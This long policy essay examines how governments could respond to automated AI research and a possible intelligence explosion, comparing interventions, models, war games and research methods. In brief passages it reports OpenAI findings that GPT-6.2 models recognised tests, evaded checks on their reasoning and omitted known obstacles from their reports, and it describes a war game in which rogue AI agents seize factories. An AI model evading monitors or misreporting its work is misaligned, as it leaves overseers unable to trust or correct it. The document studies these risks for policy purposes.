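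The United States has begun to fund neglected research. *AI Forge* (2026), a joint programme of DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation, aims to give university teams access to frontier models, computing power and expertise. It lists 15 problems in understanding AI systems, keeping them under control and making them resistant to attack, which DARPA says industry neglects because they have no immediate commercial use. The agencies plan to revise the list every six months. When they announced the programme in June, they gave no budget and were still asking what universities could contribute.

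On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*. Having one official clearly responsible helps in an emergency. To respond within days, the force would also need technical staff, legal powers and direct access to the companies' evidence.

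## Which interventions matter most, and what the answer depends on

Officials with limited time and political support have to decide which of these measures to pursue first. People who have studied the question favour five different priorities, though many would accept parts of the others.

Some people would prohibit automated AI research. In Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute calls such research "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He argues that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. MIRI's researchers would halt all frontier AI development by international agreement.

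Others would limit the pace of research. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thinks AI should advance only as quickly as confidence in its safety allows (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). He would combine stronger safeguards with a coordinated slowdown when developers need time to build that confidence. Amodei's waiting period and the AI Futures Project's Plan A have the same aim.

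Those who would start with transparency think nobody yet knows enough to choose the right limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

Supporters of preparation expect upheaval at almost any speed of AI progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls for building new institutions and better decision-making tools before the acceleration begins. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster on the way to advanced AI, rather than on winning the race or slowing it.

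The Trump administration would mostly leave developers free to compete. Dean Ball shares its worry about losing economic growth and falling behind other countries, but he also supports audits and embedded evaluators, which puts him closer to the transparency camp.

### Whether automation will speed up progress

Of the 25 people interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Sixteen doubted explosive growth because of technical constraints such as computing power, so at least 11 people held both views. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven interviewees worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine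 were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits.

Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often thought this would require conceptual breakthroughs. Company staff see unreleased results, but their employers attract investment by making big promises. Academics have less reason to exaggerate, though one said that colleagues who raise the subject risk being treated as crackpots.

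The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk about automated research probably took it more seriously than those who didn't. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations. One author, working alone, identified the themes, and Claude classified the participants' positions.

The most detailed argument that intelligence alone can't produce very fast progress comes from Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Luuk points out that a superintelligent AI would begin with the knowledge people already have. To learn more about the physical world it would have to run experiments, and an experiment takes the same time however clever its designer is. Archimedes was brilliant but could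 not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and measurements of later centuries. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012.

Luuk's model describes intelligence as a number, β, from 0 for choosing ideas at random to 1 for always choosing the best one available. If a share r of the available ideas is productive, the chance of picking a productive one is

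β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose one researcher has a β of 0.9 and another has 0.1. If half of all ideas are productive, the first succeeds 95% of the time and the second 55%, so the first is 1.7 times as fast. If only 1% are productive, the first is 8.3 times as fast. The speed ratio can never exceed 9, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1.

Luuk concludes that believers in a very fast takeoff face a dilemma. Intelligence hardly helps when most ideas work, and although it helps a great deal when most fail, in the physical world those are the problems that need slow experiments. In his simulations, where a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one, even an agent that chose perfectly needed 902 units of time in the physical world, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. He would therefore restrict what AI systems can do and know, rather than how intelligent they are. For example, an AI might need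 approval from several people through separate hardware before it could change critical infrastructure.

This argument is good for drugs and new weapons but weaker for AI research. Luuk accepts that digital trial and error can run quickly and in parallel, and most AI research is digital. A three-month training run does impose the kind of delay he describes, but an experiment on a small model may take minutes. The limit of 9 also depends on the values he gives the two researchers, and would be 100 if the weaker one had a β of 0.009. And the model assumes that a cleverer researcher never finds a faster test, although people regularly find faster tests.

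The July break-in at Hugging Face supports Luuk's emphasis on access, but also suggests companies may struggle to enforce the restrictions he recommends.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that there is no evidence of the process. Sixty years after Good's paper, no system had shown sustained improvement without people. In experiments designed to produce it, systems improved slightly for one or two cycles and then levelled off. People had devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025, and performance had risen smoothly with computing power. If AI were taking over its own improvement, each gain should have become cheaper. Instead, annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi concludes that the progress came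 from company spending, and that talk of superintelligence distracts the public from job losses, bias and the power of a few firms.

Some of this evidence was weak even when he wrote. MMLU scores can't go above 100%, so models that already answer most questions correctly can't raise their scores much further. Sixty years without an explosion is also poor evidence, because for nearly all of that time no machine could do AI research.

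His data ended in the third quarter of 2025, just before the period when METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. According to Hyperdimensional, Anthropic disclosed in November 2026, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. A company can be sued for misleading statements in such a filing, so this is better evidence than a blog post.

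The rest of El Louadi's case has held up better. No company has disclosed an AI that sets its own research agenda. Some critics of METR's study attribute Anthropic's progress to its spending on computing power, which they say is growing even faster. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Mint that attempts to have AI train new AI systems have so far brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

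The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop was much closer to that point, partly because they used Anthropic staff's estimate that AI made them four times as productive. If the true figure were between about 1.3 and 1.7, their method would give a result similar to Naam's. METR's central estimates imply that AI had raised the pace of Anthropic's progress about 1.6-fold by October 2026, though over a slightly different period, so Naam may be closer to the truth about the current loop. He admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

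If automation does cause an explosion, the case for pacing and prohibition strengthens the most. If it doesn't, leaving developers free to compete looks better, and so do El Louadi's proposals for dealing with harms that are already visible. Preparation is useful either way. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike even without an explosion.

### Whether governments can act competently in time

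For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds of questions in early 2025. They doubted that most were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical as the study went on. The results suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term, and there has been none so far.

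Governments may not notice that they need to act. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that if AI improves quickly inside companies, officials may recognise new threats from weapons or hacking too late to prepare. The Institute for Security and Technology says there are no agreed signals for when AI self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

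The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, can stop reflecting the danger, while a vague one is hard to measure. One researcher at a frontier developer expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare". Another participant worried that a limit set too early would block useful work and one set too late would be useless.

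The paper's abstract says that almost all participants favoured transparency, but in the detailed results only five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. The most common suggestions were mandatory reports on automation, more visibility into internal deployment, and meaningful human oversight.

The case for pacing is stronger if governments are competent, because somebody has to judge when a model is safe enough to proceed. People disagree about what to do if governments aren't competent. Ball doesn't want officials to write technical standards yet. A supporter of prohibition can argue that a simple ban requires less judgement than a licence. One former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

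Governments can also become more competent. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to advise senior officials and AI companies directly. That is only slightly more than the nonprofit METR raised in commitments over six months.

### Whether delay helps safety more than it helps rivals

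In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson says caution matters most in the period when the most extreme risks emerge. The article cites estimates, based on interviews with researchers, that automation could make progress two to 20 times as fast. The larger the actual speedup, the more a delay during it would matter compared with a delay beforehand.

But safety work also needs capable AI. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that every frontier developer plans to use increasingly capable systems to monitor agents, protect its computers and study how models work. If a pause kept the best models out of this work, it would waste part of the time it gained.

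In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which governments wouldn't pace research until automation passed a threshold for severe risk. Companies would then have incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. But Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the policy's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, especially if governments regulated badly.

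How much a rival gains from a delay depends on whether whoever reaches advanced AI first wins permanently. Mueller says in RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026) that treating AI as a winner-takes-all race can itself make conflict more likely. In some plausible scenarios in another RAND analysis, countries that lose the sprint could pull ahead later if they were better at managing risks and recovering from disruption. That possibility weakens the objection that any delay would let China win. It weakens it least for a very fast explosion, the case that most worries supporters of pacing, because a lead of a few months might then be decisive.

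If delay mainly helps safety, the case for pacing AI development is stronger. If delay mainly helps rivals, the United States would do better to compete and prepare, or to slow down only jointly with China, as Plan A proposes.

### Whether loss of control or concentrated power is the greater danger

Someone who mostly fears loss of control may want only a few developers, each under close supervision, while someone who mostly fears concentrated power would want many developers and wide access to their models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. This would make it harder for one government to dominate, but also harder to stop every developer in an emergency.

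There is recent evidence for both fears. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests was better at evading checks on its written reasoning. Both results make it harder to tell whether a model might escape human control, though neither shows that one has. On concentrated power, half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use. El Louadi cites a figure that four firms already control 90% of computing power, which would be a problem even without an intelligence explosion.

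If loss of control is the greater danger, prohibition and strict pacing matter more. Transparency and competition matter more if the greater danger is concentrated power, and a government-run project then looks much worse. Better security helps with both dangers. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI research agents already have insider access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Anyone who secretly took over such an agent could influence the AI systems the company builds next.

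### Whether later AI can solve the problems

If AI will soon be able to align its successors and advise governments well, the main task is to reach the first trustworthy system safely, and a long halt would delay that help. If it won't, governments have to do more themselves beforehand. The case for prohibition is also stronger if the unsolved problem is how to control AI.

Automated researchers have done well on faults that people can already measure, but developers also need them to report honestly what went wrong. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that its two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A safety team that relied on such reports could become too confident.

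### Options that do well on several trajectories

A government doesn't have to settle all these questions before it acts. Sarma and colleagues look for policies that perform well across a range of plausible trajectories. They also propose a taxonomy of the activities through which AI could contribute to its own improvement, which is useful because different activities may call for different rules. For instance, an AI that fixes bugs in training code needs less oversight than one that decides what to train.

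*Maintaining Freedom of Action* (Chessen, 2026), also from RAND, examines seven possible American strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration. Each relies on unsettled assumptions, so Chessen warns against committing to one too early or too late.

Fist and colleagues set five conditions for acting under this uncertainty. A measure should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. Their 23 recommendations include more transparency, better verification technology and stronger defences against disruption. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, compares such measures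 to fitting a car with pedals and sensors so the driver can slow down or change course in a crisis.

The table compares several measures on three trajectories, and its entries are judgements. In a slow acceleration, progress becomes a few times faster and then stays at that pace. Ball's conservative case, with noticeably better models every one or two months instead of every three or four, would be an example. A fast acceleration is a full intelligence explosion. In a failed acceleration, AI does much of the research but progress soon returns to its old pace.

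| Intervention | Slow acceleration | Fast acceleration | Failed acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and embedded evaluators | Time to learn from the data and set limits | Useful only if officials can act within weeks | Cheap, and could show that stricter rules are unnecessary |
| Security and limits on AI agents' access | Useful throughout | Very useful if in place beforehand | Still prevents theft and accidents |
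| Defences against pandemics and hacking | Time to build and install them | Useful only if built beforehand | Still useful against ordinary threats |
| Waiting period for new models | Modest delay | Gains months, but doesn't stop the acceleration | Little benefit and little cost |
| Chip export controls | Weaken as rivals build their own chips | Hold back rivals that still need foreign chips | Lost trade for little gain in safety |
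| Long ban | Hard to sustain for years | Largest benefit if everyone obeys it | Large loss of benefits for little gain |
| No new rules | Room to correct some mistakes as they appear | Little chance to correct them | Lowest cost |

Reporting, security and general defences do reasonably well in every column, so people who disagree about an explosion can support them. The results of a ban vary the most, so the case for it depends heavily on how likely a fast acceleration is and how bad it would be.

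Choosing only measures that work well in every scenario also has drawbacks. These measures don't slow a fast acceleration much, and a government that kept all its options open might still be collecting evidence when it was too late to act on it. Powers that take effect on an agreed signal would reduce this risk, but governments haven't yet agreed on the signals.

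## How research on these questions is done

People who study how governments could handle an intelligence explosion borrow their methods from economics, law, history, military planning, engineering and forecasting. Most specialise in one method, but they need to know enough about the others to judge how much to trust a result.

### From Dafoe's programme to the 2026 agenda

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) is an early overview of the field, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford. It divides the work into three areas: what AI could do and how soon; how companies, governments and the public would compete over it; and which institutions people would ideally build. Dafoe chose not to rank the problems because he thought researchers should specialise according to their skills and interests. To motivate the work, he imagined a company that expected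 to develop AI with superhuman abilities in 6 to 24 months, including lie detection and "potentially AI research itself".

In May 2025, MIRI's researchers organised *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* around four possible futures: an international halt, an American national project, light regulation, and mutual threats of sabotage. Unlike Dafoe, they said which future they wanted, the halt, and gave it the most attention. They listed about 400 research questions but admitted that many were one or two steps away from a project somebody could start. One is what computing power governments would need to monitor after a halt. A researcher might make this manageable by asking how small a cluster could still train a particular kind of model.

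By September 2026, Chan and colleagues had devoted a whole paper to the last item on Dafoe's list. They wrote for policymakers, and most of their proposals are measures a government could adopt. The research agenda has become narrower and closer to legislation, with less attention to Dafoe's question about ideal institutions.

In 2018, Dafoe described scholarly attention to AI as "negligible". Today GovAI, RAND, MIRI, Forethought, Epoch AI and METR work on these questions, as do university economists and lawyers, the British government's AI Security Institute, and staff at the AI companies.

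### Economic models and experiments

Ho and Whitfill, for example, estimate r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They counted papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications, using subject tags such as "natural language processing", and then used Bayesian statistics to get a range of likely values for r. Their code is public, so a newcomer can rerun the analysis with different assumptions.

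The first weakness is the data. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they assumed the rate was constant, although reasoning models may have sped up progress. The measure of research effort also needs checking, because Chan and colleagues describe it as a count of authors, but Ho and Whitfill say they counted papers.

The other weakness is the equation, which economists have tested on quantities that grow by a few per cent a year. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. After full automation, the research workforce could grow that much within months or years.

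The result can also depend on a single assumed number. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson examines a formula in which ρ (rho) describes how well labour can replace compute. If the two start with equal weight and ρ is negative, even unlimited AI labour can make research at most 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast. That maximum is less than 6 when ρ is −0.4, 32 when it is −0.2, and about 1,000 when it is −0.1. Davidson quotes Epoch AI's admission that it knows of no good estimate of ρ for AI research.

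Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments, including one that would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and measure how much they improve the software. Suppose that ten times as much compute lets them improve it twice as fast. If λ is 1, compute then has a weight, ε, of 0.30 in research effort. With compute fixed, r is multiplied by 1 − ε, so an r of 1.5 falls to 1.05, just enough for progress to accelerate. If the extra compute made them three times as fast, ε would be 0.48 and r would fall to 0.78, so progress would fade. The experiment would have to be precise enough to distinguish a twofold speedup from a threefold one.

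A second experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A third would measure how much progress comes from better data, perhaps by training old and new algorithms on both old and new data. If data accounts for most of the progress, a software-driven explosion is less likely. But Ho and Whitfill point out that testing an algorithm at frontier scale takes a frontier company's computing power, so outsiders can do only part of this work.

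A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post would rather study what prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as its difficulty learning continually or from few examples. That would help predict when full automation might arrive. Ho and Whitfill's experiments are about what would happen afterwards, so neither approach can replace the other.

### Reading a statute

Legal researchers can start more easily because laws are public. Kwon and Casper, for example, studied whether American and European rules cover AI systems that companies use only internally. A lawyer doing this work finds out whom a law covers, what triggers each duty, when the company must act and who receives the information, then tests the wording on a case.

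Suppose a company updates a model every week and uses it to write training code, but never releases it. A lawyer would ask whether the company has placed the model on the market, whether each update counts as a new model, and which version an assessment has to cover. An assessment every three months would examine only one of about thirteen versions. Kwon and Casper found a gap of this kind.

Legal analysis of this kind produces a list of gaps in the law, sometimes with wording to close them. Its main weakness is that a regulator or court may read the same words differently, and courts have had little time to interpret laws this new. Careful researchers give the strongest competing reading and explain what would decide between the two. They also need technical help, since a lawyer can't judge whether an update counts as a new model without knowing what the update changed.

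### Choosing a historical comparison

MacAskill and Hadshar studied Intelsat to learn how countries might share control of advanced AI when one of them is far ahead. They used the organisation's history, including its ownership shares and voting rules, to work out why the United States and its allies accepted the terms. They then considered whether similar terms could suit an AI project, and produced a design for an institution. The design's main weakness is that it rests largely on one success. Studying joint projects that collapsed or never began might lead to different conclusions.

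A historical analogy is sound only if both cases share the cause that is supposed to produce the result. With Intelsat, that cause includes a lasting American lead. Similar size is not enough. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies are spending more, relative to the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, but this does not show whether a government could run the AI effort.

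Researchers should also choose cases without regard to how the cases turned out. Dafoe gives two examples of how hard it is to recognise an important technology. About ten years passed between the discovery of penicillin and a demonstration that convinced a major funder. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers built their aeroplane. But people remember these examples because the inventions worked. To find out how often pessimists are wrong, a researcher would also have to collect pessimistic forecasts about inventions that failed.

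The choice of comparison group affects the estimate even when there are many cases, as the government-role workshop's historical data showed. A good study reports the result for each reasonable group and identifies which differences from AI would make the estimate too high or too low.

### War games and tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play officials or executives in an invented crisis and discuss what they would do. RAND's exercises use a format called "The Day After", which RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* traces to earlier studies of nuclear proliferation.

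*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) used a game to study what the United States would need if AI agents attacked it. The players, who needed no preparation, played members of the National Security Council's top committee. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread around the world and were taking over factories. Notetakers recorded the discussion, and analysts compared the notes from four sessions to find which judgements the decisions depended on and which plans and abilities the players lacked.

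The players wanted a much faster way to identify the attacker because their preferred responses to the two possible attackers were incompatible. If China had attacked, they would have treated it as an act of war and prepared for Chinese action around Taiwan. If an AI had acted alone, they would have needed China's help to lock down networks.

This finding partly reflects the game's design, because RAND hid the attacker's identity. The players' doubts about shutting down dangerous machines are more useful. They didn't know whether officials could turn off only the riskiest systems, or which infrastructure to disconnect first. A government can check outside the game whether it has a plan for such a shutdown.

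In the game described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), China had begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at every intellectual task. Then an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The game showed how people's beliefs affect their choices, but it couldn't test whether those beliefs were right.

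The AI 2027 exercise, named after a scenario by the AI Futures Project, begins later in the race, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives the number of sessions and the typical endings, but not the results of individual sessions.

| Exercise | Sessions | Players | Recurring findings |
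|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4, of two hours each | 50 in total, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts | The response depended on who had attacked; players lacked plans for shutting down selected systems |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16 per session in RAND's standard format | Players who expected a lasting advantage for the first country to reach AGI wanted more aggressive action |
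| AI 2027 | More than 30, of four hours each | 8 to 14 per session, including AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists | Most sessions ended in superintelligence; all had cyberattacks, and a few led to world war |

The endings of the AI 2027 exercise are poor evidence about how likely superintelligence or war is, because the exercise starts with automated programming and a close race. The scenario and the exercise also aren't independent evidence, since the authors used more than a dozen earlier sessions to write the scenario. The AI Futures Project claims, more modestly, that the exercise has helped its own thinking and that of many participants.

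In another game, Intelligence Rising, players represent both states and AI developers. A company can therefore resist its own government or play one government off against another, which a game with only officials can't show as directly.

The number of sessions matters more than the number of players, because people in one room influence each other. If groups would make a certain choice half the time, there is still a 1 in 16 chance that four groups in a row would make it. Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between sessions, and in one session nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, so the sessions are hard to compare. RAND plans to look for trends once it has run a scenario often enough. A stronger design would randomly assign groups to versions that differ in one fact, for example by telling half of them at the start that an AI was responsible.

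The results also depend on how boldly someone plays the rival. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an exercise in which members of two US House committees played the US government and an AI agent played China's. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. An agent like this could play against many groups, which would make their results easier to compare. However, the operations it learned from had all been detected, and they may not include China's most successful ones.

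Exercises can also train the people who would have to respond to a crisis, and the practice may be useful even if the crisis they rehearse never happens. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a crisis involving AI.

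### Technical work on verification

Engineers who work on verification have to assume that the other side will cheat. The record-checking system proposed for data centres is meant to let an inspector confirm what the chips have done without learning business secrets. Its designers started with the tricks an operator might try and looked for a procedure that would expose them. Other engineers can build the resulting design and attack it. Its main weakness is that it can't detect undeclared data centres.

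Researchers also have to measure false alarms. If a fault makes one honest record in 1,000 fail the check, an inspector who checks 300 records at a time would find at least one failure in 26% of inspections, even if the state is honest. The procedure therefore needs a way to investigate a failed check before anyone accuses the state of cheating. Only tests on real equipment can show how often honest records fail, so this work needs hardware and money as well as a good design.

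### Structured forecasting

Some forecasters extend a measured trend into the future. Chan and colleagues did this to estimate when AI could complete research projects that take people months. They used METR's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that an AI completes about half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months at first, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, AI could complete months-long tasks by mid-2028.

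The choice of trend makes a large difference. If an AI can do 16-hour tasks today, five doublings would bring it to 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work. That takes 15 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower one. The test tasks may also be tidier than real research, and a system that succeeds half the time still needs someone to find its failures.

Other forecasters combine people's judgements, as the government-role workshop did. Researchers can check how far to trust those judgements by scoring the forecasts once the results are known. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the result. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, the score is 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A lower average over many questions means more accurate forecasts. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2035, but forecasters can add questions that will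 have an answer within a year, such as whether an outside assessor will find that a second AI company has doubled its pace of progress.

The AI Futures Project offers people $100 for finding an error in its work and at least $250 for an argument that substantially changes an important forecast. These sums are small for the work involved, but they encourage critics to be specific.

### Why the evidence is limited

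Much of the evidence that would settle these questions is inside companies, so outsiders have to make estimates and show how uncertain they are. For example, Chan and colleagues estimated how many AI researchers one developer could run. They estimated that OpenAI's computers could produce about 10^13 tokens, or pieces of text, a day. On a set of research tasks, AI systems had used about 500,000 tokens for up to eight hours of work. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers. Because the second figure could be ten times too high or too low, they gave a range of 2 million to 200 million. Anyone with better figures can correct the estimate.

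A company that gives researchers inside access may redact the best evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's report. Before starting, researchers can agree with the company on what it may remove and on their right to say whether a conclusion depends on the removed material. They can also base as much of the argument as possible on evidence that others can check.

Results also go out of date quickly. Smith and colleagues ran their exercise in spring 2025 and set it in late 2025 or early 2026, but RAND didn't publish the report until October 2025, when that period had almost begun. AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, so a survey of how its staff worked could have been out of date before it appeared. Researchers can limit this problem by dating their data, publishing their code so that others can update the results,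 and stating conclusions that depend on measurable conditions, such as what happens if r is above 1, which stay useful longer than claims about r's present value.

Many researchers also have a stake in the outcome. Chan and colleagues include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Companies may benefit from attention to their technology, while nonprofits may depend on donors who already consider it dangerous. RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency work partly with gifts from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, and states that donors have no influence on its findings. Disclosing these ties helps readers look for bias but doesn't remove it. Sharing the data and inviting critics to choose some of the tests would do more to counter it.

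The field is also small, so apparent agreement can be misleading. Dafoe thanked Tallinn, Toby Ord and Dario Amodei for their help in 2018. Chan and colleagues thank Ho, Cunningham and Wu for comments and also rely on their studies, and they cite work by Davidson, who is one of their co-authors. These ties don't make the papers wrong, but a reader should check whether several papers use the same data before counting them as separate support for a claim.

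The hardest problem is that no intelligence explosion has happened, so nobody can test a complete theory against a past case. Researchers can test parts of a theory, such as whether small experiments predict large ones. They can also say in advance which results would count against the theory. In the worked example with r at 1.5, the first doubling of software efficiency took six months, and the second should be faster. If the second took seven months, the estimate of r would look doubtful.

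## Open questions for early-career researchers

One person could make progress on any of the eleven questions below in three to twelve months. Several come from published agendas. Anthropic (2026) published one in May for its Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects using information from inside the company. The institute wants to know how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, how to measure the speed of AI research, and whether governments or companies should have the power to slow it. IFP asks which research activities a pacing policy should cover. The rest address gaps in existing work.

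### Law

How should a statute define automated AI research? A reporting duty or waiting period has to cover an AI that designs experiments for its successor, but not one that corrects a spelling mistake in training code. A definition based on any use of AI would cover nearly everything, since Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying that almost all its programming involves AI. The taxonomy by Sarma and colleagues is a better starting point. A researcher could collect 20 cases from companies' published documents, draft three definitions, and ask five lawyers and five engineers to apply each definition to every case. If they disagreed about more than a quarter of the cases, Congress would do better to list specific activities than to use a general term.

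Could a president lawfully order a developer to stop one internal research project within 72 hours? Officials need to know before an emergency, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists emergency plans among its open questions. The Defense Production Act lets a president prioritise some work, but it doesn't clearly let a president stop other work. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers threats that come largely from abroad, so it fits a foreign customer of an American data centre better than an American company. A researcher would first write a scenario and the order the president would sign, then read these and similar laws, along with court rulings on their past use. If an existing law supports the order, lawyers can prepare it now. Otherwise Congress would have to create a narrow power in advance.

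How can evaluators get access without spreading trade secrets? A law that requires embedded evaluators must specify what they may read, copy and publish. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants them free to publish, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security, which someone has to define. A researcher could start by listing the conclusions in METR's assessment of Anthropic, then ask METR what evidence each one required and compare METR's arrangement with the secrecy rules for bank examiners. If evaluators could do the sensitive work on company premises, a law could ban copies and still allow full access, but if they had to take evidence away, the government would need to provide secure offices.

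### Economics and statistics

Which indicators of automated research are hard to game? Governments need to know before they attach penalties to any of the fourteen that Chan and colleagues propose. Different measures already give different results. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests suggested a faster trend with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. A researcher could create accounts and usage logs for a fictional company, then ask accountants and former AI staff to make its research look less automated without changing the research itself. The first step is to describe the cheapest way to fake each of three indicators. If a company could shift an indicator substantially at almost no cost, no penalty should depend on it alone.

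How long should a waiting period be? Legislators need a number, and proposals so far range from 14 to 90 days. The sample project below shows how one person could study this.

What evidence would change experts' minds about an intelligence explosion? CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that new data may not settle the disagreement, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. A government waiting for better evidence needs to know whether any would help. A researcher could list ten events that might happen within a year and ask believers and sceptics how likely each one is. Suppose believers give an event a 60% chance and sceptics 20%. If it happens, the odds that the believers are right should triple, so someone who started at 50% should move to 75%. If both groups gave similar probabilities for every event, officials should stop waiting and choose measures that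 work under both views.

### Engineering

How well can a data centre operator distinguish AI research from ordinary programming? A government needs the answer before it can limit only the research. Operators can't do this reliably today. A researcher could rent a few chips, have an open model do both kinds of work, and record power use and network traffic, starting with 20 runs of each kind. They could train a program to tell the two apart, and a colleague could then try to disguise the research. The program would have to be very accurate, because if 1% of jobs are AI research and it classifies both kinds correctly 90% of the time, about 11 in every 12 alarms will be false. If the disguise works, regulators will need the developer's own records. IFP wants the government to open hardware test sites to nonprofits, which would allow larger trials.

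How small a cluster can do useful AI research? The answer affects who has to register or accept inspections. The MIRI researchers' draft treaty sets its limit at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, while the American export rule allows about 750. A researcher could start by reproducing one published result on a single chip, then give AI agents the same published research tasks with one, four and 16 chips and compare their results after two days. If the agents with 16 chips made real improvements to training methods, a limit of 750 would leave a lot of research unmonitored.

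### Political science and area studies

Would a trigger agreed in advance make officials act sooner? IFP's version of pacing depends on such thresholds, which help only if officials act on them. To test this, a researcher could give 40 former officials or policy students the same mixed evidence about a company's pace, and give half of them a written trigger as well. The first step would be to try the materials on four people. With only 40 participants, the difference would have to be large to be convincing, such as 16 of 20 acting in one group and 8 of 20 in the other. If the trigger had no noticeable effect, a legislature could make the first response automatic.

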